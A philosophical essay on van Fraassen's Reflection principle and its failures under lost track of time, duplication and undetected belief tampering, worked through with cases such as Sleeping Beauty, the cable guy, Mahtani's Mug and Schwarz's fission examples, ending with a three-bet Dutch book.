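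For the prisoner, 11.30 p.m. is not a stopping time. Schervish and colleagues describe such a case as one where the later time arrives while the agent's credence that it has arrived is strictly between 0 and 1. At 11.30, the prisoner's credence that it is 11.30 will be 2/3 if clock A is right and 1/2 if clock B is right. If clock A is right, telling him the time at 11.30 would raise his credence in heads from 1/3 back to 1/2, because he would realize that the light was not yet due to go off.

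"When clock A reads 11.30" is a stopping time, because he can tell when it has come by looking at the clock. If clock A is right, this is 11.30 p.m. If clock B is right, it is an hour later, when the light will already have gone off if the coin landed heads. The four possibilities below are equally likely.

| Right clock | Coin | Credence in heads at 11.30 p.m. | Credence in heads when clock A reads 11.30 |
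|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A | tails | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | tails | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 5/12 | 1/2 |

When clock A reads 11.30, he might see that the light has gone off and become certain of heads. This possibility balances the cases where his credence falls to 1/3. It is missing when the true time is 11.30 p.m., because that time excludes it and he doesn't know the true time. If he supposes that his credence will be 1/3 when clock A reads 11.30, he should give heads 1/3 now, since the coin landed heads in one of the three rows with that credence.

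He should also defer to the credence he will have when clock B reads 11.30, which will be 1/2 in every case. One of these two moments really is 11.30 p.m., so whether he should defer to his credence at a given moment depends on how he picks out that moment. Whether he should defer to a person's credence can likewise depend on how he picks out that person, which matters once there are several copies.

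The alternative condition, that learning that the time has arrived would make no difference to the opinion, holds for most other subjects. The prisoner can still trust his 11.30 opinion about yesterday's weather, even though he doesn't know at 11.30 what time it is. The light and the clocks give him no evidence about that weather, and being told the time wouldn't either.

### What knowing the time guarantees

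In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proves a more general result about agents who may lose track of time. A run is one complete way that events might unfold. The agent's local state at any moment of a run contains all the information she has then. A system is synchronous for her if she is never in the same local state at two different times, so she always knows what time it is. She has perfect recall if her current local state always fixes the sequence of states she has been through.

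If both conditions hold, General Reflection does too, so her present credence lies within the range of credences she may later have. At any later time, her possible states of information divide the runs into groups that don't overlap, and each group lies inside one of the earlier groups. Her present credence is then the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely each group is. Synchrony isn't enough without perfect recall, because someone who expects to forget something can violate General Reflection even if she will know the exact date.

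Without synchrony, Halpern proves only that the present credences of agents with perfect recall are a weighted average of their possible later ones. The weights need not be the probabilities of having those later credences. For the prisoner at 11.30, the state in which his credence in heads is 1/3 has weight 0 and the state in which it is 1/2 has weight 1, although he thinks he is equally likely to be in either. His present credence of 1/2 is at the top of the range from 1/3 to 1/2, so he satisfies General Reflection, but he violates the 1984 formula. He also satisfies Pettigrew's weak averaging principle but not the strong form, which requires every weight to be above zero.

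Halpern admits that these weights look strange but thinks our intuitions are unreliable here, because we form them on cases where people know the time. The prisoner knows that at some point he will see the clocks read 10.30 and 11.30 with the light on, so the weight on that state can't measure his chance of getting that evidence. This is a fair explanation of the weights, but it leaves the prisoner with little guidance. He satisfies the principle by ignoring one of two equally likely opinions, so the principle doesn't settle what he should think on the supposition that he will hold the ignored one.

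Halpern thinks the prisoner should trust all the later beliefs that he is aware of having. He isn't aware of having a belief *at 11.30*, because he doesn't know when that is. To show that this is the only problem, Halpern changes the story so that the prisoner knows clock A is right, and the jailer turns off the light by his own clock, which agrees with either A or B. The prisoner sees the same things and draws the same conclusions about the coin, but now knows when it is 11.30. He expects the light to be on then with probability 3/4 and off with probability 1/4, so his expected credence at 11.30 is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

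The weaker theorem holds if an agent divides a run's probability, in any proportions, among the moments of that run that she can't tell apart. It can fail if she instead gives each of those moments the run's full probability and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The two methods give the same result for Collins's prisoner, whose clocks show each pair of readings only once that night, but not for Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters may wake twice with the same memories.

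### The cable guy

An agent who always knows exactly what time it is can still seem to violate Reflection if she considers what she will believe at *some* future time. Alan Hájek's cable guy paradox (2005) is an example. *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* (Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff 2008) describes a cable guy who will come to your house between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., with every moment equally likely. You can bet at even odds that he will come by noon or that he will come after noon.

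The two bets look equally good. But however early he comes, a little of the morning will have passed first, and during that time the rest of the morning will be shorter than the afternoon. So if you bet on the morning, you are certain to wish at some point that you had bet on the afternoon, whereas you may never regret betting on the afternoon. Hájek considers a principle, Avoid Certain Frustration, that forbids choosing an option if you are certain that a rational future self will prefer the alternative, unless this is true of both options. The principle requires you to favour the afternoon, but Hájek rejects it, and Kierland and colleagues agree with him.

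They support this by weakening "certain" to "nearly certain". Suppose the cable guy might come from 7.55 onwards, making the morning period five minutes longer than the afternoon. The morning is now the better bet, with a probability of 245/485, or about 0.505. But you will regret choosing it unless he comes in the first five minutes, so you are about 99 per cent sure of regret. Near certainty of regret is not a good enough reason to take the worse bet, and it would be odd if the last one per cent changed that.

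Reflection itself holds in this case for a fixed time. For example, there is a 1/4 chance that the cable guy will have come by 10 a.m., and your credence that he comes in the afternoon will then be 0. If he hasn't come by then, six hours remain, four of them in the afternoon, so your credence will be 2/3. Your expected credence is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which is the same as your credence now.

The same holds all morning. Let s be the fraction of the morning that has gone by. With probability s/2 he has come, and your credence that he comes by noon is 1. Otherwise it is (1 − s)/(2 − s). The average is

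s/2 + (1 − s/2) × (1 − s)/(2 − s) = s/2 + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2.

You are certain that your credence will be below 1/2 at some time in the morning, but you are not certain that it will be below 1/2 at any particular time.

### Naming the degree of belief instead

Hájek's explanation is that Reflection refers to a particular time, whereas Avoid Certain Frustration doesn't. Kierland and colleagues accept this as far as it goes, but they think the reference to a time is inessential. According to their thesis, principles that tie your present opinions to your expected future ones need not say *when* you will hold those opinions. They must say *which degree of belief* you will have. Their replacement for the 1984 formula is Quantified Reflection. For every proposition X and every probability x,

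Pnow(X | (∃t)(Ft & Pt(X) = x)) = x.

Here Pnow and Pt are your credences now and at t, and Ft means that t is in the future. Supposing that you will give X a credence of x at some future time or other, you should give X that same credence now.

Their argument starts from a case that ordinary Reflection covers. If God tells you that at time t1 you will have credence 0.6 in a proposition, you should have credence 0.6 in it now. If God says only that you will have that credence at t1 or at t2, it seems your credence now should still be 0.6, and adding more possible times shouldn't change this. They restrict the principle to ideally rational agents, who always conditionalize, never lose information, and know, for any given time, whether it is still to come.

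The cable guy doesn't refute Quantified Reflection, because there is no particular credence below 1/2 that you are certain to have. He does cause trouble for versions that mention a range of credences. Kierland and colleagues distinguish a closed version, which they accept,

P(X | (∃t)(Ft & Pt(X) ∈ [x, y])) ∈ [x, y],

from an open one, which they reject,

P(X | (∃t)(Ft & Pt(X) ∈ [x, y))) ∈ [x, y).

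The square bracket includes the endpoint y and the round bracket excludes it. You are certain that your credence in the morning will at some time be at least 0 and less than 1/2. The open version would require your present credence to be in that range too, which would rule out the correct answer, 1/2. The closed version allows 1/2 because it includes the endpoint. If you were certain that your credence would at some time fall below 0.4, the closed version would require your present credence to be 0.4 or less.

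Kierland and colleagues argue that a principle has to name the degree of belief because otherwise you can't know how far to move. If you lower your credence that the cable guy will come in the morning to 0.49, you may overshoot. You will reach 0.49 only if he hasn't come by about nine minutes past eight, and if he comes at 8.05, your credence will never have been lower than about 0.495. However little you lower it, he may come before your credence would have fallen that far.

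This argument proves too much, because they apply it even when the time is known. In their example, God tells you that you will regret a choice at a particular time, without saying how much, and they hold that this gives you no reason to avoid the choice. But if you are certain that your credence in X will be below 1/2 at noon tomorrow, the probability-weighted average of your possible credences at noon is also below 1/2, so Reflection requires your present credence to be below 1/2, even if you can't yet say how far below.

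### Choosing when to stop

The optional stopping theorem gives a better explanation of why naming the degree works. A gambler who bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin will have, on average, the same amount after the next toss as before it. Such a quantity is called a martingale. According to the theorem, if there is a limit to how much she can win or lose, she can't improve her average result by choosing when to quit, as long as she bases the choice only on the tosses so far. She would do better if she could see the future and quit at her highest point.

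The credences of an agent who keeps conditionalizing behave like the gambler's money. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, points out that they form a martingale, and that van Fraassen's principle for an agent certain of her later credence is a special case of this. Credences also stay between 0 and 1, so they always meet the requirement of a limit.

Now suppose you plan to buy a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, at a price of x dollars, as soon as your credence in X is exactly x. If you know your own credences, you will recognize that moment when it comes, so it is a stopping time. Whenever it comes, you will think the price fair. By the theorem, the plan must also look fair today:

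Cr0(X and my credence in X is x at some time) − x × Cr0(my credence in X is x at some time) = 0.

Rearranging this gives Quantified Reflection. The principle doesn't need to specify the hour because the degree of belief already picks out a moment that the agent can recognize.

This also explains why the open range fails. There is no first moment at which you favour the afternoon, because at any moment after eight you already favoured it a moment before, so you can't follow a plan to act as soon as your credence in the morning drops below 1/2. You could plan to act when it reaches 0.49, but there is about a 2 per cent chance that the cable guy will come first and take your credence to 1. Weighted by their probabilities, these two possible credences average 1/2, allowing for rounding (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.49).

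Kierland and colleagues note that the paradox needs someone who can feel regret without having a first moment of regret, which real people can't do. If you look at your watch only once a minute, you are no longer certain to favour the afternoon at some point, because there is a 1/480 probability that the cable guy comes before you first look.

Quantified Reflection also handles Collins's prisoner, although he isn't one of their ideal agents, since he doesn't always know whether 11.30 has passed. If clock A is right, his credence in heads will be 1/3 during the hour before midnight. If clock B is right and the coin landed tails, it will be 1/3 during the hour after midnight. If B is right and the coin landed heads, the light will go off when B shows midnight, and his credence will jump from 1/2 to 1 without ever being 1/3. So his credence will be 1/3 at some time in three of the four possibilities,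 and the coin landed heads in one of those three. His credence in heads should be 1/3 now on the supposition that it will be 1/3 at some time, but it stays at 1/2 on the supposition that it will be 1/3 at 11.30, a time he can't recognize.

The problem is harder when you are uncertain about both the time and the degree of your future credence. Kierland and colleagues suggest combining Quantified Reflection with the law of total probability, and leave the calculation to the reader. That law requires a partition, but your possible future credences may not form one, because you can hold several in turn. The probability that at some time you will give the morning 1/3 is 3/4, and the probability that at some time you will give it 1 is 1/2. Both will happen if the cable guy comes between ten and noon. Before averaging, you have to choose a moment that occurs exactly once, such as the first time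 your credence is either 1/3 or 1, which is again a stopping time.

### A self that has been switched off

Suppose someone will switch the forecaster off tonight and restart her after either one day or five, with equal probability. Her credence that the river will flood is 1/2. If it floods, the town will evacuate her building on the third day and keep it empty for the rest of the week. How long she stays off has nothing to do with whether the river floods, and when she restarts she won't be able to tell how long she was off.

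If she finds the building empty, she will be certain of a flood. If she finds people in it, she can rule out only the case in which five days have passed and the river has flooded, so her credence in a flood will be 1/3. She has a 1/4 chance of finding it empty, so her expected credence in a flood when she restarts is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. She can therefore defer to "my credence when I restart", because she will know when she has restarted.

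She can't defer in the same way to "my credence tomorrow". If she is running tomorrow, only one day will have passed and the building will certainly be occupied, so her credence will certainly be 1/3. But supposing that she will be running tomorrow with that credence gives her no evidence about the river, so she should stay at 1/2. With a reliable date display, she would see that only one day had passed and keep her credence at 1/2, so the difficulty would not arise.

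### A change at an unknown moment

An undetected modification reverses the advice about leaving out the time. Suppose the forecaster will read the instrument tomorrow for a signal about rain at the end of the month. At an unknown time in the ten days after that, someone will multiply her odds on rain by 16 without her noticing. As before, her credence in rain will be 0.8 after a positive signal and 0.2 after a negative one, and the tampering will raise these to about 0.985 and 0.8.

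She is therefore certain today that she will give rain 0.8 at some time, either before the tampering if the signal is positive or after it if the signal is negative. Quantified Reflection would require her to give rain 0.8 now, when she has learned nothing about it. She isn't one of the ideal agents for whom Kierland and colleagues intended the principle. The argument from optional stopping fails for her too, because after the tampering she would think a price of 80 cents fair when her evidence supports only 20.

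In this case she needs to know the date, because the chance that her later self has already been changed depends on it. If the tampering is equally likely at any moment of the ten days, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will have happened by one day after the signal. Supposing that her credence in rain will be 0.8 then, she should give rain 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.74 now. If she supposes instead that her credence will be 0.8 five days after the signal, she should give rain 0.5 now, and for nine days she should give it 0.26.

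She might prefer to rely on the last credence she has before the tampering. She won't recognize it as the last at the time, so this is not a stopping time for her. This does no harm if the tamperer picks the moment at random, because she would learn nothing about rain from knowing that the moment had come. It also does no harm if he decides by looking only at the signals she has already seen. Suppose she will get one signal today and another, equally reliable, tomorrow, and he will tamper after today's signal if it is positive and after tomorrow's if it isn't. Her last untouched credence will be 0.8 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.16, or 1/17 with probability 0.34, and the average is still 0.5.

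Unlike the gambler, a saboteur who already knows tomorrow's signal can raise the average. If he strikes after whichever signal leaves her more confident of rain, the average of her last untouched credences rises to about 0.6. Her last untouched credence will then be 0.8 only if today's signal is positive and tomorrow's is going to be negative. Those signals cancel out, so if she supposes that it will be 0.8, her credence in rain should be 0.5.

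## What if there will be several copies?

Frank Arntzenius's 2003 article, which contains the prisoner cases, also describes a case of duplication. You are on Earth and know it. At midnight someone will create a perfect duplicate of you on Mars, with your memories of this evening. Suppose the two of you then wake in rooms that look alike. Each knows that one of you is on Earth and the other on Mars, but neither can tell which one they are. Arntzenius thinks you should no longer be certain that you are on Earth, and 1/2 is the natural credence.

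If you wake on Earth, you haven't forgotten anything, but you can no longer be certain where you are, because somebody on Mars now also seems to remember last night's view of Earth. When you saw it, that view was enough to establish where you were, because nobody on Mars had that experience or seemed to remember it. The traveller to Shangri-La lost his certainty in much the same way.

Reflection fails as a result. You are certain tonight that the person who wakes in your bed will be on Earth, and equally certain that this person will be only half sure of it. If you deferred to her, you would have to start doubting tonight that anyone in your bed will be on Earth. Arntzenius expects some readers to insist that she should stay certain. He replies that it is at least permissible for her opinions to become more spread out overnight, and that this is enough for a rational person to violate Reflection.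 (Whether the duplicate is also *you* is a separate question, which belongs to the next section.)

A person's doubt about who she is need not affect her other opinions. If both duplicates of the forecaster see the same positive signal, each will give rain a probability of 0.8, and she can defer to either about rain. The difficulty extends to other opinions when the number of duplicates depends on what she wants to know. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin tonight and makes the duplicate only if it lands tails. It isn't obvious whether a person who wakes up afterwards should still think heads and tails equally likely.

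### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question through a puzzle about one person who may wake twice. In Elga's version (*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, 2000), researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

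Elga argues that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. She could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday in any case and could wait until that night to toss the fair coin. So heads and Monday is as likely as tails and Monday. All three situations are then equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

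David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty already knew that she would wake up, so waking up gives her no evidence about the coin. She should give credence 1/2 to the situation where the coin lands heads and it is Monday, and 1/4 to each of the two tails situations. If she learns that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails situations, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. She has to accept this figure even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet.

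Elga's answer conflicts directly with Reflection. On Sunday Beauty gives heads 1/2, but she is certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday morning. She won't have suffered any cognitive mishap by then, because the researchers don't give her the drug until after the first waking. She also won't have learned anything that rules out a way the world might be. Elga therefore treats the case as a counterexample to even a heavily qualified version of the principle.

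Lewis's answer avoids this conflict but leads to another. Suppose the researchers always tell Beauty on Monday afternoon what day it is. On Elga's view, she then returns to 1/2, her credence on Sunday. On Lewis's view, she moves to 2/3, and she knows on Sunday that she will. This conflict is harder to explain away because Beauty departs from her Sunday credence when she knows what day it is. On Elga's view, she departs from it only while she has lost track of the time, as the prisoner with two clocks did.

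Some philosophers think that Beauty does learn something when she wakes. Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, considers the sentence "I am awake today". On Monday it expresses something Beauty expected all along, but on Tuesday it expresses something that is true only if the coin landed tails. Beauty doesn't know which day "today" refers to, so Fusco has her keep every combination of coin and day in which the sentence would be true if she said it. This rules out only heads and Tuesday, and if the four combinations started out equally likely, her credence in heads is now 1/3. The change now looks more like ordinary learning, but the answer still conflicts with Reflection, because Beauty can foresee the change on Sunday. She also knows on Sunday what day it is, so she doesn't then hold the four equal credences that the calculation starts from.

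### The Mug

The philosopher Anna Mahtani's card game The Mug raises the same kind of problem without any dispute about the right credences. The players are you, Bob and Carol. The dealer picks one of you at random to be the "mug" and another to be the "lucky player". He deals the mug a black card, the lucky player a red card, and the remaining player a random card from a full pack. You all know the rules, but not who has which role. Before anyone looks at a card, each of you has a credence of 1/2 that two of the three cards are red.

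Each player then looks at their own card. Suppose Bob sees that his is black. If two of the cards are red, the chance that he would get the black one was 1/3. If only one is red, his chance of getting a black one was 2/3. His credence that two are red should therefore be

(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3.

By the same reasoning, anyone who sees a red card should have a credence of 2/3.

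So before anyone looks, you can be certain that the mug will have a credence of 1/3 and the lucky player a credence of 2/3. Both will reason perfectly from the priors you share, and both will know everything relevant that you know now and more, so they seem to be people you should defer to. But since you are certain what their credences will be, deferring to the mug would require you to have a credence of 1/3 now, and deferring to the lucky player would require 2/3. You can't do both, and you should clearly stay at 1/2.

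The remaining player is no better a guide. That player gets a red card exactly when there are two red cards, so if you suppose that the player will have a credence of 2/3, you should be certain that two cards are red.

Hedden had argued that such a conflict couldn't arise. He relied on the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people with the same priors can't have different credences in a proposition if those credences are common knowledge between them. The mug and the lucky player have different credences, and everyone knows what they are. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem assumes that each person's possible evidence forms a partition, and the mug's doesn't.

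Mahtani also describes a version in which the players live qualitatively identical lives on three different planets, and each knows that she is one of the three but not which one. They are in effect copies of each other. The arithmetic stays the same, so a person who expects to be copied three times and to have her copies play this game can't defer to both "the copy that will be the mug" and "the copy that will be the lucky player", even though nobody has tampered with either copy.

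### Recognizing evidence as one's own

Mahtani traces the problem to the mug not knowing that he is the mug. Suppose the mug is Bob. He learns that Bob's card is black, but not that Bob is the mug. If you learned only that Bob's card was black, your credence would also move to 1/3. But if you also learned that Bob is the mug, it would stay at 1/2, because Bob had a 1/3 chance of being the mug however many red cards there are, and the dealer was bound to give the mug a black one.

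Her remedy is to restrict deference to people who will recognize their new evidence for what it is. You should defer to someone under a description if you are certain that their later credences will be yours conditionalized on whatever they learn, and that they will know this is what the person of that description has learned. Bob knows that he is Bob, so you can defer to "Bob". His credence is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and the average is 1/2, your present credence. You can't defer to "the mug", even if Bob is the mug.

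This restriction restores the partition that Briggs's proof of Qualified Reflection requires. The mug might learn that Bob's card is black or that Carol's is, and both can be true. But Bob will learn either that his card is black or that it is red, and exactly one is true. More generally, if a person is sure to recognize her evidence as hers, it includes the fact that this is everything she has learned. Two different bodies of evidence can't both be everything she has learned, so they exclude each other.

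Bronfman independently reached nearly the same condition. He holds that deferring to an expert may be appropriate under one description but not another, depending on whether the expert can tell that the description fits her. Stopping times place a similar requirement on dates, since the person must be able to tell when the specified time has arrived.

The condition rules out too much if taken strictly. In the version with three planets, the copy on the second planet doesn't know she is there. You can still defer to "the copy on the second planet" about the cards, because finding out which planet she was on wouldn't change her opinion of them. Schervish and colleagues made a similar allowance for times that the agent can't recognize, and one can extend it to copies.

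### The hats

*Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2011) proposes a different remedy. In its example, Alice, Bob and Carol each put on a hat in the dark. A separate toss of a fair coin has decided whether each hat is black or white. When the lights go on, each person will see the other two hats but not their own. In the dark, each has a credence of 3/4 that the hats are not all the same colour, since this is true of six of the eight equally likely combinations.

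Once the lights are on, at least one of the three people will see two matching hats and have a credence of 1/2 that all three hats are the same colour. If the colours differ, exactly one person will see a matching pair, and the other two will be certain that the colours differ. If the hats are all the same colour, all three people will have a credence of 1/2. So everyone knows in the dark that somebody will soon have a credence of 1/2 and good reason for it.

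Under the Group-Reflection Principle, as Bovens and Rabinowicz formulate it, if you suppose that some member of the group will have a credence of at most *k*, your own credence should be at most *k* now. This would require all three people to drop from 3/4 to 1/2 while they are still in the dark. Bovens and Rabinowicz find the unrestricted principle highly counterintuitive and would restrict it to members who have at least as much information as everyone else in the group. Nobody with a hat qualifies once the lights are on, because each person can see a hat that someone else can't.

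Mahtani's remedy is more permissive. It lets you defer to all three people by name. If you suppose that Alice will have a credence of 1/2, for instance, you can infer that she will see matching hats, and your own credence should then be 1/2. What you can't do is defer to someone picked out by what she will see. To turn this into a description of one person, Mahtani has someone put the three players in a secret random order, and defines the "Selected Player" as the first in that order who sees two matching hats. Suppose you found out that the Selected Player was Carol and that she saw two white hats. If her own hat is black, she is bound to be the Selected Player, and this combination has probability 1/8. If all three hats are white, she is the Selected Player only if she comes first in the order, and the probability is 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24. Your credence that the colours differ should be

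(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/24) = 3/4,

the same as before.

Mahtani also changes the story to show that the rival remedy can fail. Everyone swallows a tablet before the lights go on. The Selected Player's tablet is a placebo, but the other two contain a drug that will make people irrational without their noticing. If only rational people belong to the group, the Selected Player is its best-informed member because nobody else is left. The restricted principle then requires the Selected Player, while still in the dark, to defer to the Selected Player's later credence of 1/2. That is still wrong, because the tablets have nothing to do with the hats. The same thing could happen if someone modified every copy but one. The original can't assume that the only sound copy left is a good guide without also knowing how the others came to be modified.

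Bovens and Rabinowicz used the hats to make a betting argument that they later withdrew. In the dark, a bookie sells the group a bet for $3 that pays $4 if the colours differ. When the lights go on, he buys the bet back for $2 from someone who sees matching hats, and so makes $1 whatever the colours are. The argument ignores strategy. Because the players share their winnings, someone who sees matching hats should consider how her offer to sell would affect the group. If the colours differ, hers is the only offer and the group loses $2 on the sale. If all the hats match, the other two will also offer to sell, and her offer changes nothing. So she has good reason not to sell at that price, even though her credence that the colours differ is 1/2.

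Bovens has since objected to Mahtani's remedy as well. In *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024), a reply to her book *The Objects of Credence*, he argues that there are simpler ways to protect Reflection from both The Mug and Sleeping Beauty. Simpler conditions can help. Qualified Reflection, for example, already excludes the mug because it requires a partition, and it does so without mentioning self-recognition. But Bob's possible evidence forms a partition and the mug's doesn't, even if they are the same person, so anyone who applies that condition still has to decide how to describe the person whose evidence it is.

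### Updating across fission

Both Mahtani's condition and Bronfman's assume that a later self who knows who she is will conditionalize in the ordinary way, but it isn't clear that a copy should. In *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2015) argues that we can determine how the beliefs of copies should relate to those of the person they came from without deciding whether that person survives.

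His example is Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While Fred is asleep, a machine will scan and destroy his body and send out a signal from which other machines can rebuild him. If a fair coin lands heads, the signal will reach only Monday. If it lands tails, he will wake up on both moons. His successors won't know at first which moon they are on.

Schwarz proposes a two-step rule he calls shifted conditioning. The first step moves the credence Fred gave each possibility to whatever comes next in that possibility. If two successors come next, they have to share it, because "you can't bequeath more than you own". The second step is to conditionalize on the new evidence. Fred gave heads 1/2, and all of that goes to heads and Monday. He also gave tails 1/2, and an even split gives 1/4 each to tails and Monday and to tails and Tuesday. These are Lewis's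 figures for Beauty. A successor who learns that it is Monday will therefore give heads 2/3, and Schwarz accepts that this could be right even if that successor is about to toss the coin himself.

A rival approach keeps Fred's credence in heads at 1/2 throughout by letting evidence affect beliefs about the world only through what it implies about the world as a whole. According to Conitzer (2016), a version of this approach called the Halfer Rule leads to an "egregious violation" of Reflection in a simple example. This can happen with two copies if someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to each copy. A copy who sees heads learns, about the world as a whole, only that some copy has seen heads. That rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely combinations. The coins differ in two of those, so her credence that they differ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It also rises to 2/3 if she sees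 tails. The original would therefore know in advance that both copies would become more confident that the coins differ, whatever they saw.

Shifted conditioning avoids this. A copy who sees heads also rules out the possibility that the coins differ and she is the one who sees tails, and her credence stays at 1/2. Schwarz's own example is the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. An observer who follows the rival rule and starts with a credence of 1/2 in this interpretation could move to 2/3 after one measurement, whatever the result, and would become more confident with every further measurement.

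Schwarz also argues that his rule leads to the most accurate beliefs as the original judges it, but this depends on whether one averages the copies' inaccuracy or adds it up. Suppose Fred can choose the credence *x* in heads that his successors will have when they wake. If he averages their squared errors when there are two of them, he minimizes 1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × *x*² by choosing 1/2. If he adds the errors up, two successors can be wrong after tails but only one after heads, so he minimizes 1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × 2*x*² by choosing 1/3. An original who adds would want her copies to disagree with her even though she trusts her own opinion. Schwarz prefers the average, because a group of people who share a false belief doesn't get closer to the truth when one of them leaves.

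An answer for Fred doesn't automatically carry over to Beauty. In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz treats her as a possible case of fission, because her Monday beliefs will also fix her Tuesday beliefs if the coin lands tails. On this view the answer is 1/2, though he says he seems to be alone in using fission as the model. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he argues that the answer depends on whether there are real norms for how beliefs should change over time. It is most plausibly 1/2 if there are, and 1/3 if there aren't. Unlike Fred, Beauty also can't keep what she learned on Monday if the coin lands tails. Schwarz (2025) points out in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* that she is therefore bound to fall short of the ideal norms and needs a rule that makes up for it.

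The shifting step can also produce credences that differ from those the copies' evidence seems to support. Suppose Fred knows that he is one of two people living alone on identical planets, and that one of them will be split in two tonight. He gives 1/2 to being that person. Tomorrow there will be three people in situations that look the same, but by Schwarz's rule each of them should give 1/2 to being the one who wasn't split and 1/4 to being each of the other two. Someone who went only by present evidence would presumably give 1/3 to each. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), Schwarz argues more generally that rational belief need not be proportioned to the evidence.

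If Schwarz is right about Fred, a copy can know exactly who he is and still be the wrong person to defer to. Once the successor on Monday has looked around and knows who he is, his credence in heads is 2/3. Fred knows this in advance, but his own credence should still be 1/2. He can instead defer to "a successor picked at random", once each successor has found out where he is. There is a 3/4 chance that the one picked will be on Monday with a credence of 2/3, and conditional on that, Fred's credence in heads should also be (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. If the successors follow Elga's reasoning instead, the successor on Monday will have a credence of 1/2, and Fred can defer to him but not to one picked at random. The description Fred should use to pick out a successor to defer to therefore depends partly on how the copies will update.

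### Copy 1 and the copy that will be modified

A copy's opinion can mislead the original because the copy doesn't know which one it is, or because it doesn't update as the original would. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the copy would believe if somebody told it who it was. The mug, who doesn't know which one he is, would go back to 1/2 once he found out, and you could then agree with him. A copy with a doctored prior would still reason from that prior even after being told.

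Both problems can affect the same copy. Suppose a machine will make two copies of the forecaster tonight and put them in rooms 1 and 2. Each will read her own instrument, which is as reliable as the original and errs independently of the other. Someone will multiply one copy's prior odds on rain by 16, and neither copy will remember the plan to do this. As before, the unmodified copy will give rain a probability of 0.8 after a positive signal and 0.2 after a negative one, while the modified copy will give it about 0.985 and 0.8, respectively.

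The original now learns that one of the copies will assign rain a probability of 0.8. Her own confidence in rain should depend on how she picks out that copy and on how the tamperer chooses which copy to tamper with. He might toss a coin, or he might look for a copy with a negative signal and toss a coin only if the signals match.

| Copy that will give rain 0.8 | Right credence if he tosses a coin | Right credence if he looks for a negative signal |
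|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The untouched copy | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| The modified copy | 0.2 | 0.27 |

Suppose there are two copies, and a coin toss decides which one has her prior altered. Copy 1 knows which copy she is from the number on her door, but that doesn't make her trustworthy, because there is an even chance that her prior is the altered one. The original can instead defer to the unaltered copy, whichever one that is. That copy doesn't know she is unaltered, but finding out wouldn't change her opinion about rain.

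It would change her opinion if the tamperer had looked for a negative signal. The untouched copy will then have seen a positive signal unless both signals were negative. The chance of at least one positive signal is 0.96 if it is going to rain and 0.36 if it isn't, so the original's credence should be 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.36) ≈ 0.73. The untouched copy makes no mistake in giving rain 0.8, but if she knew that he hadn't tampered with her, and how he chose, she would also lower her credence to 0.73.

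Learning that she is the modified copy would move her credence in the wrong direction. After a negative signal, she gives rain a credence of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If she found out that the tamperer had picked her because of that signal, she would realize that the other copy's signal might well be positive, and her odds would rise to 6 to 1, a credence of about 0.86. The original's odds should be 6 to 16, a credence of about 0.27. The remaining factor of 16 comes from the doctored prior, which she would still have after learning who she is.

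## Must an agent's beliefs cohere with those of a modified self?

A forecaster who faces a 25 per cent chance of tampering should give rain a probability of 0.65, supposing that she will later give it 0.8, as the calculation with Distorted Reflection showed. Van Fraassen's 1984 argument for Reflection implies that this gap lets a bookmaker take money from her whatever happens. The bookmaker needs to know no more about the weather than she does, and uses only bets that she or her later self considers fair. If the loss shows that she is irrational, something is wrong with the advice to correct a modified self's opinion.

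### The three bets

Let L be the proposition that her later credence in rain will be 0.8. She gives L a credence of 0.5.

For bet 1, she sells the bookmaker a ticket tonight for $0.65 that pays $1 if it rains. If L turns out to be false, they cancel the sale and she returns the money. She thinks the price is fair because her credence in rain given L is 0.65.

Bet 2 also takes place tonight. She wins $0.075 if L is true and loses $0.075 if it is false. The bet is fair because she thinks L is equally likely to be true or false.

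Bet 3 takes place tomorrow, and only if L is true. The bookmaker charges her later self $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The later self has a credence of 0.8 in rain, so she thinks this price is fair too.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later credence is 0.8 and it rains | −0.35 | +0.075 | +0.20 | −0.075 |
| Later credence is 0.8 and it stays dry | +0.65 | +0.075 | −0.80 | −0.075 |
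| Later credence is something else | 0 | −0.075 | no bet | −0.075 |

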